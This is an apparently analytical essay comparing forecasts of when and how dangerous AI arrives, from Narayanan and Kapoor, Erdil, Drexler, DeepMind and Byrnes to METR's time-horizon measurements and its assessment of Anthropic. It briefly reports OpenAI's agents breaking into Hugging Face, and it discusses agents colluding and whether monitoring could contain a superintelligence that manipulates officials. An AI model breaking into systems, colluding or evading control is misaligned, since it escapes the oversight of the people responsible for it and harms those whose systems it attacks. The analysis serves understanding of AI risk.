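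Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction in the essay that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people, equipped with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, and points out that each generation of forecasters has beaten what looked like the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this improvement supports their view, since people improved by mastering new tools and can do the same with AI.

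A draw between AI systems and the best teams would fit the prediction, and a steady lead for AI would count against it. Neither result would be much evidence about danger, because an AI system could break into a power company's network without being good at forecasting elections.

### Resilience instead of control over development

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI. Phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords, shows the difference. Restricting what people can write would obstruct honest users, so the best defences are filters on incoming mail, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which work whichever program wrote the email.

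Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Stephen Downes, who writes on education technology, lists their three objections to extraordinary measures: governments would restrict activity because of harms that have not occurred, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for them, and bypass normal policymaking. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many more organisations to act, and warn that governments that don't invest in it may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

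In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner separately argues for using "adaptation buffers", her term for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Her proposal helps with the move from world A to world B, when a system that only three firms could afford becomes cheap enough for thousands. But the buffer helps only if somebody uses it to strengthen defences.

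The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access makes a government better able to respond to a surprise. It asks whether officials who suddenly needed to cut off money to terrorists would find that easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example is fair for threats that require fast, central action. It is a weaker argument against spam filters and hospital backups, which a government would want whether access is wide or restricted.

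### What changed in 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treated recursive self-improvement as a side issue, writing that their argument would hold even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". They held the same position that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), arguing that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

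In 2026 the exception, previously given in a footnote, became part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He said he was not worried about it, because no milestone inside a company would suddenly put everybody out of work. He also said that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

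By November, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement was the first item on a new research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit laboratory that will repeatedly test AI on long, messy tasks that are hard to grade. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, including AI research. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the AI research papers that agents wrote.

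They still believe that human and organisational change sets the pace, but they now put more effort into removing obstacles. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether the trials can be made faster. In 2025 they cited self-driving cars as a case where safety rightly slowed development. In 2026 they criticised continued resistance to the cars, arguing that the cars are safer than human drivers. If reforms like these succeed, AI will spread faster, so the decades electricity took to spread are now a weaker guide to how long AI will take.

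### How fast people have taken up AI

In its 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. To buy the sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can fit a language model into their work without rebuilding an institution around it because it is so general and resembles a human assistant in some ways.

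Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey of doctors in which most respondents used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

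Their essay made a similar point about the whole American workforce. By August 2024, 40% of adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The study behind these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people produced about a quarter more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it, but the overall gain was much smaller because so few working hours involved AI.

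All these numbers date from 2025 or earlier and describe weaker systems than today's. They also measure different things. Hours of use are the better guide to economic growth, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on that question. But AI can influence decisions with far fewer hours of use. The AI Futures Project mentions suspicions that American officials used a chatbot to devise the tariffs of April 2025, which the government denied. If they did, one session would have changed US tariffs on many countries while adding almost nothing to the statistics on AI use.

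### If the danger arises inside a laboratory

The stronger objection in the AI Futures Project's reply is that the danger depends mainly on adoption by AI companies themselves, then by governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can put a new model to work immediately. Anthropic's own model already writes most of the company's code, which supports this part of the reply. Even if hospitals took thirty years to change their procedures, that would not delay an intelligence explosion.

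Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system built this way would still meet limits outside the laboratory. It would need permissions, money, equipment and people's cooperation, which it would not get by redesigning itself. They see this as a reason to put defences at those points. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could get past such limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues call that belief technological determinism, because it assumes that enough intelligence will overcome any institution.

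Their answer works better for benefits than for harms. A new drug reaches patients only after regulators, doctors and insurers agree to it, but a cyberattack doesn't need anyone's approval. A hospital has to reject a tool that fails one time in ten, while a criminal who can try a thousand times may be content with one that fails nine times in ten. Caution in safety-critical work therefore slows the careful users most. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger came from inside a developer and didn't depend on customers adopting anything, so slow diffusion gave no protection. Stronger security at Hugging Face might have, which supports the case for resilience but not the hope that slow adoption will allow decades to build it.

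It is also unclear whether monitoring and restricted permissions would hold against a highly capable system. The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems near the human level, partly to gain time, but compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. An organisation facing spies has to worry about the loyalty of its staff as well as its passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control without alignment doesn't seem especially hard. That is easier to accept for a tool with a narrow job than for tens of thousands of agents building their own successors, when no person reads most of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This omission matters because armed forces have strong reasons to accept risks that a hospital would refuse.

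The AI Futures Project notes that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken decades only because current methods waste data, and better learners might need far less. This is a good answer to the claim that learning from the real world must be slow, but a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would still have to cover an enormous distance before anyone could show that it killed fewer people than human drivers do.

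### Erdil's slower road to full automation

Erdil takes the laboratory route seriously but is less confident than Kokotajlo that it will work. In their November 2026 discussion with Patel, he said the evidence did not justify high confidence that the software feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out.

As a simplified example, suppose the first tenfold gain in software efficiency takes a year. If each further tenfold gain takes half as long as the one before, the next three take less than eleven months together. If each takes twice as long, because the easy ideas have been used and researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments, the next three take fourteen years. The first year could look the same to observers in both cases.

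If better software alone can't keep the loop going, developers need more chips, more data from real work, and progress on the many tasks that AI still can't do. Erdil therefore expects the change to come through broad automation of the economy. For 2027, the year in which Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

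Erdil gives about a 20% chance, against Kokotajlo's more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, more than a decade later than Kokotajlo expects, but the gap between the dates exaggerates their disagreement. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points behind Erdil's median, and a slower route to automation accounts for the other 30 between 2029 and 2040. Raising only his chance of an early explosion from 20% to 55% would then move his median from 2040 to before 2029, so the two could agree entirely about the slower route and still give dates twelve years apart.

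According to Patel's summary, they both say that their probabilities don't differ hugely, and that at either figure civilisation needs a serious plan for how AI may transform the world. Both want the United States to stop antagonising China if safety is going to require a global treaty. They disagree about what to do immediately, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development. They also disagree about how well people would be treated by AI systems that outnumber and outthink them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems are mostly pleasant.

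Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 because the two rest on different accounts of cause and effect, and that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. Erdil nonetheless holds a coherent intermediate position. He shares Kokotajlo's account of how an explosion would happen but thinks it less likely. Evidence that automated research was accelerating itself would quickly move him towards Kokotajlo's view, while Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the same evidence and still expect institutions to hold back the effects of that research.

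### What the two positions imply for the five quantities

Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for AGI, and they think people might not recognise it even after someone built it. Their timeline concerns effects on society. In 2025, they said 2027 would be much like 2025. Erdil sees a substantial risk of full automation early on, followed by a long period in which it becomes steadily more likely. A government that planned only for his median of 2040 would ignore a one-in-five chance that full automation is about two years away.

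Narayanan and Kapoor think the largest cost is reorganising work around AI, which falls on every organisation that uses it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so price would not keep them from criminals for long. Erdil expects computing power to remain the scarce input for longer. If new capabilities keep requiring more chips, the first dangerous systems should be expensive, and their developers will need a growing economy to pay for them.

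The two positions also imply different kinds of centralisation. Narayanan and Kapoor want power over AI dispersed, and they oppose nonproliferation partly because it would strengthen a few large companies. In the case Erdil considers more likely, a company a month ahead in software could not easily turn its lead into permanent dominance, because rivals with similar amounts of hardware could catch up. Power would still lie with the few who could afford that hardware.

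Narayanan and Kapoor give agency less weight because they expect people to decide what authority an AI system receives and to withhold it from unreliable ones. Their forecast depends on institutions doing this even under competitive pressure. Full automation in Erdil's sense requires systems that carry out long projects without direction, so his slower schedule would delay those systems and leave more time to study what goals they would have.

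Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and decline to assign probabilities to the tails. They treat catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because research might show that the true risk is zero, and they think numerical estimates of it have no sound basis. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, by a factor of ten in one exchange, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore it. The objection is sound, because a low-confidence estimate is not an estimate of zero. Erdil does give a number, a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, which is a large probability for an outcome no government has prepared for.

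## Two views that expect something other than one scaled-up model

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Erdil all make forecasts about a few leading laboratories that train ever more capable models. Eric Drexler and a team at Google DeepMind instead think general ability could come from many limited systems working together. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects it to come from an algorithm nobody has found yet, which might need only a single gaming graphics card.

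### AI as a set of services

Writers on superintelligence used to imagine a single mind that pursues goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the services AI developers actually provide, such as translation, image recognition and search. He uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for a collection that grows to cover nearly every task, including developing new services. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI, without implying that the result is an agent.

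Drexler's main example is translation. A superintelligent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its job would still start with one text and end with another. Training it for quality and efficiency pushes it to spend all its computing on the translation. Drexler concludes that great knowledge does not by itself lead to strategic behaviour. He associates drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources with open-ended goals about the indefinite future, which a translator does not have.

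Drexler expects recursive improvement because AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Some tools might search for better network designs while others run tests. The improvement would happen across a whole research economy, so no system would have to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks developers would have little reason to build a self-rewriting agent, since it would be harder to build and would offer customers nothing extra. He would let basic research run fast with little human guidance and have people supervise the finished applications. Developers can test these before release because they don't change while in use.

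Anthropic's tens of thousands of research agents resemble Drexler's research economy more than a lone mind editing its own code. But he expected developers to build broad abilities by combining narrow systems, whereas today one general model can translate, write software and design experiments. Companies also give agents whole projects, and the economic pressure to do so casts doubt on his claim that the incentives are weak. Drexler also warned that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

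### General ability from a patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a version of Drexler's idea with agents in place of most of the services. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but together can do what people do.

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent divides up the assignment. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The agents in such a group can all run on the same underlying model and differ only in their tools and instructions. Splitting the work also gets round the limit on how much text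 a single model can consider at once.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain in use because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose the best general model costs $1 per invoice and gets 99% right, while a small specialised model costs 2 cents and gets 97% right. On a million invoices, the general model costs $980,000 more and gets 20,000 more right, which works out to $49 for each error avoided. A business that can correct a mistake for $10 will choose the specialised model and send only the hardest cases to the general one. They think specialised models might still be slightly cheaper even if the best general models became much cheaper.

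Using specialists is worthwhile only if the saving outweighs the trouble of finding, checking and connecting them, so the timing depends on these transaction costs. If they stay high, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later. If shared communication standards nearly eliminate them, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, diffusion delays only a capability's effects, but in this one it would determine when the capability itself arrives.

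The main difficulty for the hypothesis is that general models keep taking over work that used to require specialised systems. If copies of one company's model do every job, the patchwork is that company's product. Tomašev and colleagues allow for such copies, and note that sharing a base model could make a group better coordinated. Their claim about safety still holds, because a thousand copies with different tools can do things that one copy cannot. The case for many independent owners is weaker, since it depends on specialised systems remaining worthwhile.

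### What tests of single systems miss

Most safety methods assume that one developer can examine one system before releasing it. Developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on written principles, and monitor its reasoning for signs of bad intentions. These methods still help with individual agents, but in a patchwork there may be nobody who owns or tests the whole. In the financial example, each of the four agents alone would fail a test of financial analysis that the group would pass.

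A patchwork AGI might therefore arrive unnoticed. A better coordinating agent could suddenly make a network more capable even if the other agents had not changed, or agents could buy skills from one another without any coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

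Groups of agents can also misbehave in ways that testing each member would not reveal. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn, by watching the market alone, to keep prices above the competitive level, so their messages would contain no agreement. Switching off a misbehaving agent does not stop the work it has already delegated. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring that the whole system is safe, and adds that even a single AGI would raise new governance problems once it dealt with other agents.

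Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside controlled markets. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and the market would slow automatically when activity spiked. They suggest that such a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal workings. That is plausible inside the market, but owners also have to want to join it. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Agents are also valuable only if they can affect the outside world, and every channel for doing so is a possible route for harm.

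### Whether a group of agents can act as one

Companies sign contracts and pursue strategies that no employee could carry out alone. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the view that such a group can have beliefs and aims different from its members'.

For example, suppose three agents will buy a company only if it is profitable and the price is fair. The first thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that the company is profitable, and the third thinks only that the price is fair. If asked directly whether to buy, two of the three would refuse. But if they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the group buys. Someone who had tested the agents one at a time would have predicted that the group would refuse.

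A group needs some organisation to act as one, such as a common objective, shared records and a way to divide up work. A market has less of this, because its prices combine what many traders know without the traders needing to share a purpose. Drexler holds that a system of agents is not equivalent to a single agent, and that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. This is less convincing when the agents are copies of one model, since copies may reach the same conclusion without persuading each other. OpenAI's agents cooperated well enough to break into Hugging Face, so a group can act together at least for a single operation. Whether a group could pursue a hostile aim for years is unknown. A network could also do serious damage without any common aim, as when automated trading programs set off an unintended market crash.

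### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects this picture of gradual assembly and predicts a sudden jump ("foom") from an obscure research programme to superintelligence. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He believes language models will never pass this test, however much developers add to them, but he does not defend this belief at length.

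He doubts them because of how they learn. Language models get most of their ability from imitation, by learning to predict human-written text. Imitation produces impressive skills quickly, but Byrnes expects progress from it to stop near the limit of what people already know. He contrasts language models, which would not invent a grammar if trained on text without one, with children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

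In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training. He says that if developers got this to work by repeatedly retraining a language model, the learning would come from the retraining and not from imitation. He may be right, but a company would be happy with either kind of learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he has "some evidence" that the problem is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

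Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a better method exists. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people used that same design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. Engineers who want an AI to control a new robot now have to develop software for it, whereas a person given the same robot works out how to use it within hours. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to do the same.

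Byrnes also thinks a human-level system would need very little compute. Based on what he thinks the brain computes, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run it. Training would take a thousandth of the compute used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take about 2×10²². A commenter on his essay estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3×10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times more, and that this much training would cost about $200,000 in 2025. So even if Byrnes's estimate is fifteen times too low, a small company could still afford the training. Another commenter objected that counting arithmetic operations is misleading, because the brain is good at moving information through a vast number of connections, which a graphics card does poorly. If so, the cost could be much higher.

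### Why the warning would be short

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to develop as AlphaZero did, because it too could not get a head start by copying people. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. Nearly all the research on brain-like AI would likewise come before the system did anything impressive. Getting from there to superintelligence might take only one training run, and Byrnes expects it to require 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with the millions he attributes to AI 2027, and zero to two years of calendar time.

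Byrnes thinks the remaining problem would be easy by then, so the jump he expects, unlike Kokotajlo's, doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. The developers would also have little reason to release early versions, because they would not need revenue to pay for a giant data centre and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system, so the public might see nothing before superintelligence existed.

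A commenter named Ryan gave the best reply, arguing that an inefficient version of the new method should come first, and that someone with a huge cluster could make it useful long before anyone could train it on a gaming card. Ryan expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence can be trained on one. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Even for AlphaZero, Ryan estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

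Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that laboratories would turn to a new method only when language models stopped improving, and that progress would then continue from the same level at the same rate. The essay also argues that the wait could be short, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting *x* more. The language-model era is nine years old, so the rule gives it a 75% chance (9/12) of lasting three more years without a comparable breakthrough, and a 25% chance that one comes within that time. The rule contains no information about AI, but it shows that needing a new idea doesn't guarantee a long delay.

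Byrnes replied to Ryan that an early version weaker than existing language models would attract little notice, so it would not count as warning. He also thinks adding imitation would hold the new method back, just as a student learns less by repeating a teacher's words than by asking what they mean. His first point is sound, but it doesn't explain why a system that has just overtaken language models must be nearly superintelligent. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 innovations, each useful alone because evolution works in small steps. Researchers might find a few of them, build something impressive and still need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system would reach his "impressive" threshold only once nearly all the essential parts were in place. That is possible, but the existence of brains does not establish it, and an analogy with board games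 is not enough evidence for a jump that takes only weeks.

### Whether the results of 2026 count against Byrnes

In 2025, Byrnes explained why nobody had found his algorithm by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People had wanted a proof for generations, he argued, and it might still turn out to be simple. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, a language model. It ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. In the title of his blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott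 Aaronson (2026) mocks the old dismissal of language models as mimics.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) had already responded to the year's earlier mathematical results. He accepts that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, greatly improves performance, but he thinks it mostly refines abilities acquired by imitation. If a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model with a 10% chance of getting each step right will essentially never finish. If training raises that chance to 95%, the model will finish 36% of the time, even though it could already take every step before the training. He adds that mathematicians could understand the new results quickly using concepts they already had.

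The Riemann proof fits that last description poorly. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof may contain new ideas or be an enormous combination of familiar ones. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding. That standard is reasonable for mathematics, but a system can be dangerous without explaining its results.

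The amount of human help matters more. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. This supports Byrnes's claim that people still have to keep long projects on course. But Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". And nothing can check a plan for a new company the way a program can check every step of a proof.

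The results are therefore evidence against a low ceiling on language models, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. They are stronger evidence against Byrnes's 2025 forecast that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like code editors and search engines, because agents at Anthropic have since designed every experiment in a project. In 2026 Byrnes still held that language models will never do a certain kind of "figuring things out", but he said he found it hard to turn this into concrete predictions, which makes the claim difficult to test.

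His other main claim, that a cheap brain-like algorithm exists, doesn't depend on what language models can do. Progress in language models could even make his scenario more dangerous, because capable research agents might find the algorithm sooner. And as language models improve, a rival method has to be more powerful before anyone notices it, which would leave less time between the first public sign and superintelligence.

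### Cost, centralisation and warning time

In a patchwork, thousands of businesses each buy the agents they need, and nobody pays for AGI as such. Each bill is small, but the total could be enormous. Byrnes expects the total cost to be small, with researchers using something like ten specialised AI chips in practice. He sets aside the measured trends in training costs because they apply to a different kind of algorithm. In either case, a legal limit on giant training runs could fail to prevent the danger.

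Many owners could share control of a patchwork but still depend on a few companies for things such as base models, communication standards and the software that assigns tasks. A regulator could work through those companies. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, too many to license or inspect. Power could still become extremely concentrated, because the first such system might overpower every rival before others could copy it. Neither world A nor world B allows for cheap technology producing a single winner.

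A patchwork would probably give years of visible warning as agents took on more work and relied more on each other, but no single event would make it clear to a government that it was time to act. Byrnes expects a longer wait followed by almost no warning. He guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away, and thinks that even a determined developer with a clear lead could prolong the final stage by only a few months. He therefore wants researchers to work out now how to give a brain-like AI safe motives, while the method is still obscure and nobody can build one.

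## How soon dangerous AI could arrive

Nobody can measure progress towards Byrnes's algorithm, because it doesn't exist yet. Forecasters who expect the danger to come from successors to today's models can test each new model and see how fast the results improve. Many of them rely on METR, the evaluator whose November 2026 report on Anthropic moved the AI Futures Project's dates. METR converts test results into hours of human work, an intuitive measure that is easy to misread.

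### Measuring AI in hours of human work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

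p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about four hours. That person is a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who knows nothing about the project beforehand. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

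METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run rate, but the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR updated the test again on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

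A forty-hour horizon that doubles every seven months grows to about 130 hours in a year, or a little over three working weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 400 hours, or ten working weeks. After two years, the horizon is eleven working weeks at the slower rate and about two working years at the faster one.

One reason to expect the slower rate to return is that companies got much of the recent gain from reinforcement learning, which they could expand quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of that spending. The November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

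### Where the measurement gives out

The test is close to the limit of what it can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly everything, its horizon depends on the few tasks it fails, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to much longer tasks in November, but checking a month-long task against human performance means finding experts willing to spend a month on it.

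*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one of two outside examinations of the statistics, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore better established than any single horizon, though it could still be biased because METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

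The statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to thirty minutes was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But this can't explain the later gains on the harder part of the scale, where the horizon rose from one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to more than five for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That works out to a doubling every 3.7 months.

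A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "coffee-making time horizon" of about two minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

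A constant gap of 33 times amounts to about five doublings, so real work would lag behind the benchmark by only eighteen months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will lengthen every year and the benchmark will become a poor guide to dates. Four months at one company is too short a record to show whether the slower growth will continue.

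METR's own update points to the likely cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

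### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks of public models lag behind what companies use internally, so METR studied one company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and did not test the unreleased models themselves.

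Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

The public part of the case rests on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many overlapping benchmarks into one scale that covers both weak and strong models. On Anthropic's version of that scale, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

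That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choices METR made in analysing them. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores showed, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

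METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

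Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information, including most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

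The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

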